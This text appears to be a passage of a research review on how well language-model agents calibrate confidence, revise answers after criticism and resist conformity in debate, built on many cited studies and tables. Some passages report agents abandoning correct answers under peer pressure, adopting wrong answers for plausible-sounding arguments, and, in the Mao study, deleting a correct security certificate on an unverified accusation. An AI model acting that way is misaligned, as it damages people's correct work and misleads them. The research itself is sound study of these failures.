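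### How well calibrated are the newest models?

On ordinary questions, the best models have become better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an ECE of 0.069 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.086, compared with 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A human tester still had the lowest ECE. Some improvement comes automatically with accuracy, because a model that always claims 95% confidence looks well calibrated once it is right 95% of the time. But accuracy can't explain all of it, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 69% of the time, and Sonnet's ECE was half as large. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a new model, was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.344.

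Results are more mixed on harder tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.12 to 0.13, and the other models did worse. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's stated confidence was within 1 point of its accuracy, while Gemini's was off by 12 points. A team could therefore rely on GPT-5.2's top ratings for this task, but not on Gemini's.

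The bunching that Xu and colleagues found in 2023 still occurs. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from evidence. When the evidence was hard to find, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its average confidence in those 118 was 98.4%, and it was right on 81.4% of them. Only one of the five answers with lower ratings was right, so low ratings were informative but too rare to matter much. If all ratings within each of these two groups count as ties, the AUROC is about 0.57. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

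All three tests measure a model's confidence in its own answers, whereas a reviewer must rate its confidence in a verdict on someone else's work. Confidence ratings did poorly in the closest recent test of this. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three GPT-5.5 agents judge whether a given text supported a claim, first separately and then after reading one another's arguments. The AUROC of their ratings was 0.535 in the first round and 0.606 in the second. Verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than those between 0.6 and 0.7, which were right 63% of the time.

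## Revision: does criticism turn wrong answers into right ones?

An author that can't rely on confidence ratings has to judge each criticism on its content. It may keep a wrong answer by ignoring a justified criticism, or give up a right answer by accepting an unjustified one. Whether a round of review raises accuracy depends on how often each mistake happens.

### Repairs minus damage

A repair is a revision that turns a wrong answer right, and damage is a revision that turns a right answer wrong. The change in accuracy is the share of questions repaired minus the share damaged, since replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy.

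If authors revise only the drafts that a reviewer rejects, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = w\,R\,r - (1 - w)\,F\,d.$$

In the first term, *w* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *R* is the reviewer's recall, and *r* is the repair rate, the share of rejected wrong drafts that revision makes right. In the second term, *F* is the share of right drafts that the reviewer rejects, and *d* is the damage rate, the share of those rejected drafts that revision makes wrong.

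The reviewer in the earlier example flags 75% of wrong solutions and 25% of right ones. Suppose the author then repairs half of the flagged wrong solutions and spoils a fifth of the flagged right ones. If 40 of 100 drafts are wrong, the author repairs 40 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 15 and spoils 60 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 3, so accuracy rises by 12 percentage points. If only 10 are wrong, the author repairs 3.75 and spoils 4.5, so accuracy falls by 0.75 points.

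Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found this effect in real data. Llama 3.1 70B answered yes-or-no questions about short texts and then reconsidered its answers. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But it had started with over eight times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it corrected 122 answers and made 159 wrong.

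It is also harder to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. An author may replace a wrong answer with another wrong one, while any change to a right answer makes it wrong. An author that changes its answer after every criticism therefore loses every right answer that is criticized but fixes only some of the wrong ones. Yes-or-no questions are the exception, because changing a wrong answer always corrects it.

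### Self-correction in 2023 and since

The early experiments on self-correction failed mainly because models changed right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to 74.7% of GSM8K questions after two rounds of self-review. Among the answers it changed, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. GPT-4, which started with more right answers that could be changed to wrong ones, fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a single round cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

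When the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising right answers, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. In the formula, the key sets false rejections to zero. On a multiple-choice test, it also makes guessing more effective. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model told that its answer is wrong will find the right one half the time if it makes two different guesses among the other four. Guessing alone would have raised accuracy to about 88%.

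Xu and colleagues counted the answers that changed under self-correction and under peer review. On GSM8K, self-correction again made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. On Penguins, it turned a right answer wrong on 37.0% of questions. Accuracy there fell by about 23 points, so it must also have corrected a wrong answer on about 14% of questions. Under peer review, corrections clearly outnumbered new errors on both datasets, though some agents may have copied a peer's answer.

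Newer models do better at self-correction, especially when they can check an answer against the question. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several benchmarks. When they pooled the models, self-correction beat the first answer on every benchmark. The largest gains came on SAT puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A model can check a solution by substituting it into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a wrong answer to a right one on 17.9% of the puzzles and never changed a right answer to a wrong one. No model made a right answer wrong on more than 2.1% of them.

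On questions that are hard to check, revision looks more like a second guess. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11% of a multiple-choice set from Humanity's Last Exam correctly. Revision raised its score by 2.5 points. It gained 11 points on questions it had first answered wrong and lost 8.5 on questions it had first answered right, so it kept fewer than a quarter of its original right answers. Revision was compared only with a single answer, so a vote among several answers might have gained more.

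Zhang's tests of 29 open models are less encouraging. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. In a separate comparison on the yes-or-no questions, all five revision prompts lowered average accuracy across 11 models. The more forceful prompts increased damage to right answers more than repairs of wrong ones. The most impressive gain was Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 17% to 43% on GSM8K, but 17% is far below this model's usual score, so something other than its arithmetic, such as a tight token limit or a problem reading its answers, may have lowered the first score.

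The repair rate may also fall as the authoring model gets stronger. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It attributes this to strong models making few careless slips, so that their remaining errors come from deeper misunderstandings. That is plausible, but a comparison of three models can't establish it.

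### One author and three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured every term in the formula. The author was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. It wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same solutions: another instance of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of the problems. No reviewer saw the answer key. If a reviewer rejected a solution, the author received the criticism and revised once.

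| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| – became right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – became a different wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| – stayed the same | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected, of 52 | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| – became wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| – stayed the same | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |
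| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

For self-review, the formula gives

$$0.48 \times \frac{41}{48} \times \frac{9}{41} - 0.52 \times \frac{18}{52} \times \frac{3}{18} = 0.09 - 0.03 = 0.06.$$

For gpt-oss-20b, it gives

$$0.48 \times \frac{27}{48} \times \frac{12}{27} - 0.52 \times \frac{1}{52} \times 0 = 0.12.$$

So self-review found more errors than gpt-oss-20b did but achieved half the gain, 6 points compared with 12. The 6-point gain could be luck (*p* = 0.146). The 12-point gain is much harder to attribute to chance, because all 12 answers that changed between right and wrong became right (*p* = 0.0005). But the difference between the two reviewers' final scores is not significant (*p* = 0.238). They differ more clearly in false rejections, since self-review rejected 17 right answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and the reverse never happened.

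In one of the damaged answers, the author had correctly counted 17 circles. The self-reviewer objected that some of the circles must coincide, citing a theorem about nine special points of a triangle, and the author changed its answer to 7. Llama 3.1 8B made the opposite error. It praised a solution that gave the answer 6 when the right answer was 133, and repeated the solution's argument in polished language.

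Self-review did little damage only because the author ignored 15 of the 18 unjustified rejections. If it had obeyed all 18, accuracy would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%, well below the score without review. The author also ignored justified rejections of nine wrong answers, but changing those answers would have corrected only two or three of them, at the success rate of its other changes.

Tanveer calls the author's reluctance to change its answer "revision inertia", but the author was mostly reluctant when its answer was right. It changed its answer after 32 of 41 justified rejections and only 3 of 18 unjustified ones, a gap far too large for chance. It may have recognized the bad arguments, or it may have just solved each problem again. A model tends to reach the same answer on a problem it can solve and a different one on a problem it can't, so solving the problems again would produce this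 pattern even if the author learned nothing from the criticism. The reviewer would then have helped by choosing which problems to retry. Asking the author to try again without showing it the criticism would help separate these explanations.

The results also don't show why gpt-oss-20b was the better reviewer. It comes from a different company than the author model, and it may also be better at mathematics. The experiment never had it solve the problems alone, so a user with access to both models can't tell whether reviewing was the best use for it. Answering a problem with a gpt-oss-20b review took about as many tokens as producing five answers without one, but the experiment didn't test a vote among five answers.

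This is a small pilot with one author, one benchmark and one round of revision. A service limit cut off 16% of the gpt-oss-20b reviews, which counted as acceptances. The reviewer's true recall may be higher than 56%, but so may its 2% rate of rejecting right answers. All the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions. Llama 3.1 8B had mostly returned empty text with an earlier, longer prompt, so its uselessness here may depend partly on the prompt.

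The self-reviewer also rejected its own right answers unusually often, whereas Lu's team and *Verification Mirage* found that models are too lenient with their own mistakes. How strict a self-reviewer is probably depends on the model and the prompt, so a team should measure this before relying on self-review. If the rates in this pilot held for stronger authors, self-review would lower accuracy once the author was right more than about 76% of the time.

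### Justified criticism that changes nothing

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied uptake on a much larger scale. They ran four protocols on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, with every agent an instance of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In the first, one agent answered once, and in the second, one agent could try again after a failure. The third was a pipeline in which a planner broke the problem down, a solver wrote an answer, and a dedicated reviewer approved it or sent it back. In the fourth, three peers discussed a shared answer and could submit it only if all three approved.

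Agents could submit up to three answers, except in the single-answer protocol. An evaluator with access to the correct answer told them whether each submission had failed and gave a hint that didn't reveal the solution. The final scores therefore depend partly on an answer key, which a team working on a new problem wouldn't have. Accuracy on the first submission better reflects what the agents achieved by themselves.

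| Protocol | First submission | Final | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 |
| One agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 |
| Pipeline with a reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 |
| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 |

The benefit of collaboration depended on difficulty. On the two easiest of the benchmark's ten levels, collaboration raised the final score by at most about 2 points over one agent with retries. On levels 6 to 9, the pipeline added 10 to 16 points and open discussion added 14 to 20. These large gains took many tokens, equal to 22 single answers for the pipeline and 34 for open discussion. The study did not compare either method with a majority vote over that many answers.

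The dedicated reviewer was more precise than the peers in open discussion, yet its warnings had much less effect.

| | Pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer precision | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Reviewer recall | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Answer changed right after a justified warning | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Wrong answer became right after a justified warning | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answer survived an unjustified warning | 92.1% | 70.8% |

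In one case, the pipeline's reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. The rules partly explain the difference between the pipeline and open discussion. The pipeline's solver received criticism in a separate advice field and could ignore it. In open discussion, one peer's objection was enough to block an answer, which gave the group a strong reason to change it but also made it easier to talk the group out of a right answer.

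The study's counts allow a rough estimate of how many answers were repaired and how many were damaged. The pipeline's reviewer issued 5,253 justified warnings and, based on its precision, about 850 unjustified ones. At the rates in the table, these led to about 270 repairs and 70 damaged answers. Open discussion had 5,214 justified warnings and about 2,900 unjustified ones, which led to about 1,490 repairs and 840 damaged answers. High uptake increased both, but it added more repairs than damaged answers.

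Uptake probably explains only part of open discussion's lead, and better first answers may explain some of the rest. Yang and colleagues also compared the first answer the agents considered in each attempt with the one they submitted. Accuracy rose by similar amounts between the two, 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 in open discussion. But the reported rates imply that about 59% of first answers were right in open discussion, compared with 36% in the pipeline. Some of that gap arose because the pipeline made more second and third attempts at problems it had already failed. Open discussion may also have produced better first answers because the peers stated their confidence before one of them spoke, and the group could adopt a confident peer's answer.

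Two changes meant to raise uptake in the pipeline lowered it instead, though one of them improved final accuracy. In the first variant, the solver had to begin by acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. It did so but kept its answer even more often. Uptake fell to 20% or less, and final accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 82.5%. The second variant placed the criticism directly beside the current answer in the solver's working text. Final accuracy rose to 86.3%, but uptake was below 25%, still lower than in the original pipeline, so the improvement can't have come from the solver heeding a larger share of justified warnings.

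Giving the pipeline more rounds of internal review also raised final accuracy to 86.3%, using 557,000 tokens per problem. But unjustified warnings then damaged 18.3% of the right answers they targeted, up from 8.3%.

A smaller test with a weaker model reversed the ranking. Yang and colleagues ran the protocols on 835 of the problems with Google's Gemma 3 27B. Agents in open discussion again acted on justified warnings far more often, 74.2% of the time against 9.2%, but their final accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 65.6% for the pipeline and 60.5% for one agent with retries. Their first submissions scored 38.3%, below the 42.6% for a single answer. Making agents act on criticism is therefore risky when they are poor at finding or fixing errors.

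### A changed answer is often still wrong

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured how often revised answers are wrong. They tested five models in debate and self-correction on mathematics and science questions, and 14 combinations had enough data to analyze. In every one of these, at least 53% of changed answers were wrong. The highest rate was 94%, for the tiny Llama 3.2 1B in debates on GSM8K.

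The study counts any changed answer as a detected error, even if the agent changed it by chance, so it may not support its title's suggestion that the agents noticed errors but couldn't correct them. It also reports that changes to answers that were already right made up less than 2% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with its own results. In three runs of self-correction on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 changed 126 answers, and 43 of the new ones were right. Yet accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, so the model must have lost more than 43 right answers. The grading program may have been unable to read some revisions, but the study kept those too rare to explain the whole loss. The range of 53% to 94% therefore seems to include both wrong answers that weren't corrected and right answers that were lost.

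The two studies with separate counts for wrong answers support a milder version of the claim, that a new answer to a hard mathematics problem is often wrong even after justified criticism. When the author agent in Tanveer's study changed a wrong answer, the new one was also wrong in 72% of cases after self-review and 50% after a review by gpt-oss-20b. The equivalent rates, calculated from the figures that Yang and colleagues report, are 79% for the pipeline and 65% for open discussion.

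Accuracy can rise even when most changes end in a wrong answer, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy. In debates that Nilayam and colleagues ran on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes ended in a wrong answer, but accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. This contradicts their conclusion that extra agents or rounds can't raise accuracy while most changes end in a wrong answer.

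Their results also show that some models revise their answers more often than others. In debates on hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answer at 9.2% of opportunities and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1.3%, although their initial accuracy was similar. The same reviews could therefore have quite different effects on two models with similar initial accuracy.

### Criticism the author can't check

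An author can check a criticism of a mathematics solution by reworking the problem. Agents that manage software or other systems often can't make an equivalent check, and false criticism then does much more harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents 365 tasks in which an agent is given correct work and a message blaming that work for a later problem. The agent can't reach the system that holds the facts refuting the accusation, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

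In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error. The agent finds no replacement and recognizes that removing the certificate will disable secure connections, but removes it anyway. Of 14 recent models, MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, damaging correct work in 60.06% of runs. Stronger models often damaged correct work after finding the evidence that supported it. Agents were also more likely to damage work they had just finished than earlier work that came with saved evidence.

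Unlike ordinary peer reviews, these accusations contain no argument that the agent could examine, and some come from a person with authority. They are still a reason not to assume that authors will resist bad reviews as well as Tanveer's did. Mao and colleagues reduced the harm by 74% with an automatic check on the agent's actions, but the check relied on signals from the benchmark, so it may work less well elsewhere.

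### Choosing between the draft and the revision

A team doesn't have to accept every revision. Zhang trained programs to predict from a model's first answer whether revising it would help. For Qwen2.5 7B on the yes-or-no questions, always keeping the first answer gave 80.8% accuracy, always revising gave 72.3%, and revising only when the program predicted it would help gave 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder 30B on cause and effect, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the program left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every program was tested on questions that weren't used to tune it.

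*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) notes that when agents decide by majority vote, the team's accuracy need not fall even if revision damages more individual answers than it repairs. Suppose all three agents answer questions 1 and 2 correctly, but only one answers question 3 correctly and the other two share a wrong answer. Revision then damages one answer to each of the first two questions and repairs one answer to the third. The agents have one fewer right answer in total, but the majority is now right on all three questions instead of two. Damage is more harmful when the vote is close, because if only two of the three agents are right, spoiling one of their answers can make the team's answer wrong.

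## Repeated rounds and pressure to agree

After one cycle of review and revision, the agents can review the revised answers and revise again, continuing until they agree or reach a set number of rounds. A second round might catch errors that the first one missed or introduced. But in later rounds each answer reflects the others, so agreement between the agents is weaker evidence that they are right.

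### More rounds and more agents

With *n* agents, each extra round adds *n*² calls, so three agents make 12 calls with one round and 39 with four. The transcript they have to read also grows with each round.

Xu and colleagues ran four rounds on GSM8K and SVAMP and found no clear improvement over the rounds. When they varied the number of agents, accuracy rose up to four agents and fell with five. They suspect that long transcripts hurt the model. That is plausible, but they switched to a version of GPT-3.5 that accepts longer inputs for the five-agent test, so the change of model may have caused the drop. The rise up to four agents may come from the larger vote alone.

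### Persuaded, outvoted or just asked again

An agent may change its answer because a peer has a better argument, or merely because others disagree. The second reason can be sensible. Suppose four agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If one agent answers yes and the other three answer no, the probability that "no" is right is

$$\frac{0.7^3 \times 0.3}{0.7^3 \times 0.3 + 0.3^3 \times 0.7} \approx 0.84,$$

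so the lone agent should switch. If the three peers always make the same mistakes, however, they count as one opinion, and the probability is only 0.5.

An agent that switches to the majority's answer doesn't help the team, even when switching is sensible, because a vote on the first answers would have chosen that answer anyway. Discussion can beat that vote only if some agents move away from the majority or settle a tie, and they need a reason to do so other than the number of peers on each side.

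Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these reasons from a third, that an agent may change its answer simply because someone asks again. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again in three separate conversations. In one it reconsidered alone, in another it saw its peers' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning.

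| | Agents that changed their answer | Accuracy of individual agents | Accuracy of majority vote | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 46.8% | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The first two columns of figures cover only the questions with disagreement, and the last two cover all 4,900. More than a third of the agents changed their answers when reconsidering alone, so an experiment that attributes every change to discussion greatly overstates the influence of discussion. Reading the peers' reasoning made individual agents more accurate than reconsidering alone, but it didn't make the majority vote more accurate. The vote changed from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another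 107, while token use rose by 57%.

In 3,277 cases an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these (29%) it switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the answers, which corrected 349 wrong answers and made 295 right ones wrong. In another 487 cases the agent switched only when it could also read the reasoning. These switches corrected 146 answers and made 166 wrong, a worse balance than for switches prompted by answers alone, although arguments should prompt better changes. The comparison is a little unfair, because about half the answers not yet switched were right, compared with 37% at the start, which left less to correct. Chance also affects which group a case falls into, since an agent that keeps its answer once might change it on another try.

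A plausible argument can make a model more likely to accept a wrong answer. In a second experiment, Hao and colleagues used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. They presented the right answer as the model's own earlier answer, then showed it a wrong answer from a single peer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer just stated it, and 87% when the peer added a plausible argument. The same argument raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Compared with the wrong answer alone, adding text that sounded like reasoning but didn't address the question raised GPT-4o's rate to 78% and lowered DeepSeek's to 12%, so GPT-4o seems to have responded partly to the appearance of an argument.

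In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for the difference inside the model. They asked questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the share of agents that gave in ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. A single peer persuaded at most 10% of agents.

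Ni and Zou then used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is close to producing. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still represented the original country clearly more often than an unrelated one. They had apparently changed their answer without changing the step that led to it. This doesn't prove that they privately believed the right answer, since a model can work out "Spain" from the question whatever it then writes.

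In a further test, hiding the agents' own earlier answers raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in from 8% to 89%. A protocol that removes each author's draft before revision, perhaps to shorten the transcript, may therefore make authors much easier to sway.

### Right answers lost in discussion

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, measured how debate affects whole teams. They formed all ten possible teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, debated for two rounds and voted. The researchers repeated this with five random samples. The table shows the accuracy of a vote before and after debate for five of the teams.

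| Team | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy was lower after debate than with a vote in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and dataset, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. Many of the differences are smaller than the margins of error, but debate had the advantage of using nine responses per question, while the vote used three. Agents abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, and they resisted the other agents less in the second round than in the first.

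An agent with the right answer was most likely to give it up when no other agent shared it. Pressure to agree would produce this pattern, but so might luck, since the only agent to get a hard question right may have guessed and might not give the same answer again. Wynn and colleagues didn't test whether agents changed their answers when they reconsidered without seeing other agents' answers, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

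*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared how often models abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones after seeing answers from simulated peers, which gave no reasons. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, then saw six peers' answers and answered again. When three peers were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9%. Six right peers had a smaller effect: the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose from 32.7% to 51.5%.

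The experiment's design exaggerates this asymmetry. The right answer already leads in the mixed group, so making all six peers right changes less than making all six wrong. The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, correcting 98% of its wrong answers and abandoning 96% of its right ones. Gemma 2 9B corrected 5% and abandoned 18%.

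Hao and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Once they adjusted for how many peers supported an agent's first answer, wrong agents with at least one right peer switched to the right answer 8 to 9 percentage points more often than right agents switched to a wrong one. But among the wrong agents that had kept their answer when alone, 49% had no right peer to follow. So whether conformity helps or harms a team depends heavily on how good the first answers are.

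Newer models may also be less inclined to give in. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 political and social questions. The agents reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly, but in only 10–19% when told to be hostile. Yet in 92–97% of comparisons they ended with the option they started with. These were opinion questions with no right answer, so the result may not apply to problems where a peer can point out a mistake. It does show that agents' stated agreement is a poor measure of whether their answers have converged.

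### Who holds the view, and whom agents consult

A statement may affect an agent differently if the agent believes other people hold that view. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested this by presenting the same content either as reference text or as the views of six named people. Four small models answered questions from three datasets in one to three sentences, then answered again after seeing this material. The same models then acted as judges, rating the new answers for truthfulness from 1 to 5 without seeing the material.

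Attributing the content to people lowered the ratings by 0.07 to 0.15 points. Repeating the text six times without names changed them by at most about 0.02, so repetition doesn't explain the drop. The drop is small compared with the average gap of 1.59 points between the judges' ratings of answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong. A lower average is also not enough to tell whether the agents followed wrong people more or right people less. The material's claims mattered far more than its attribution to people. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a text classifier estimated the probability that an answer supported a chosen false claim. The average rose from 14% without peers to 33% when all six people made that claim.

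Another approach is to help agents choose the right peers. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents one passage per question. The same two agents always held the useful passages, but nobody told the others which two. Over three rounds, each agent picked a peer, read its answer and revised its own. A selection program learned from the results by scoring each revision against the reference answers. After 40 questions, the researchers either kept or erased what the program had learned, then ran 40 more.

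With this memory, the share of choices in which agents consulted another agent that had useful evidence rose by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma 4 31B. But the final answers didn't detectably improve. Their word overlap with the reference answers changed by −1.3 points for Qwen (95% interval −3.2 to +0.6) and +0.2 for Gemma (−0.6 to +1.0). The shift in consultation may have been too small to matter. If reading a useful answer raised an agent's score by 20 points, five more such readings per 100 would raise the average score by only one point. The agents also saw only a peer's answer, not its passage, so they had no evidence to judge whether the answer was good.

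### Attempts to make agents resist

Wynn and colleagues promised each agent a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told it to maximize its total. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as they did without this incentive, and in many cases more often.

Stronger instructions reduce conformity, but they also prevent some useful corrections. Qu and colleagues asked their models to reconsider once more after reading their peers' answers. When all the peers were wrong, this cut the share of right answers the models abandoned from 63.9% to 41.2%. When all the peers were right, it also cut the share of wrong answers the models corrected from 52.7% to 33.4%. Asking the models to reason step by step had a similar effect on both shares.

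Hao and colleagues told agents to think independently in the 20% of cases where an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Damage fell by 1.4 points and repairs by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The instruction worked much better, reducing damage in the high-risk group by 13.6 points, when the researchers used the answer key to give it only to agents that were already right. A real team would not have an answer key. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports that no filter applied after revision could separate harmful changes from helpful ones.

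Hiding identities would remove some misleading cues, especially titles. In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, when six peers disagreed among themselves, labelling one of them as a team leader or similar authority raised the share of correct answers that agents abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. The comparison by Guerra and colleagues gives a rough idea of what hiding names might achieve, but probably overstates the benefit because their reference text also removed any sign that several people held the view. Agents in a peer-review protocol would still know that several peers agreed.

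It may be more useful to avoid unanimity. *One Axis, No Brake* found that a unanimously wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites a finding by Kumarappan and Mujoo that a single correct dissenter sharply reduces conformity. Choosing models that tend to make different mistakes may make such a dissenter more likely, though it can't guarantee one.

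Qu and colleagues recommend, but did not test, making agents check each peer's answer against concrete evidence before revising. The closest evidence comes from Qiu and Gill's experiment, in which reviews improved once the critic and reviewer had to settle disputes by citing code. Requiring evidence should hinder wrong criticisms more than right ones, unlike telling agents to resist, provided the agents have something to check against.

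### When to skip the discussion

A team can also avoid the extra work and the pressure to agree by discussing only some questions. The simplest rule is to compare the first answers and stop if they agree. Hao and colleagues did this, and only 21% of their questions went to a second round.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested a stricter rule on 300 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts. A small model answered three times, and the software measured disagreement by entropy,

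$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of votes for answer *a*. With three votes, *H* is 0 if all agree, 0.92 if two agree, and 1.58 if all differ. The software called for a debate only if *H* was above 1, which means that all three answers differed. The debate had two agents and a moderator. It could generate at most 960 tokens per question, the same ceiling as the vote, though in practice the vote used much less of its allowance.

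With Llama 3.1 8B, always voting scored 40.3%, always debating 43.7%, and the rule 45.0%. With Ministral 3 8B, always voting scored 49.0%, always debating 47.0%, and the rule 50.7%. The rule beat the better fixed choice by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 points with Ministral, but these gains amount to four or five questions and are not statistically significant.

| Three first answers | Questions | Repaired by debate | Damaged by debate |
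|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate did little damage when all three answers differed, partly because voting got few of those questions right anyway. But in 31 of the 47 cases where debate corrected a wrong vote, at least two answers had agreed, so the rule skipped them. A perfect choice between voting and debating on each question would have scored 56.0%. Hu and colleagues tried to find the missed cases by prompting Llama to give one reason its unanimous answer might be wrong and then decide whether to keep it. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right, so the test couldn't identify which questions needed debate.

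They estimate that the rule uses about half as many tokens as always debating. That estimate assumes 3.6 calls per question, but three votes plus a seven-call debate on a quarter of the questions comes to about 4.7. At 4.7 calls, the rule uses about a third fewer tokens than always debating and about 60% more than always voting. A team could also respond to a three-way split by generating more answers, which the study didn't test.

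*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a leader agent consults other agents only when its confidence is low. The leader first answers alone, and the software checks the probabilities of the tokens in its final answer. If any token is too uncertain, a critic challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, it consults a supporting agent and then an expert agent, stopping as soon as its confidence is high enough.

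The table compares this method with a single answer, a vote among seven answers, and a two-round debate among three agents. Tokens per question are in brackets. GSM-Symbolic is a variant of GSM8K, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and MATH level 5 contains only the hardest problems.

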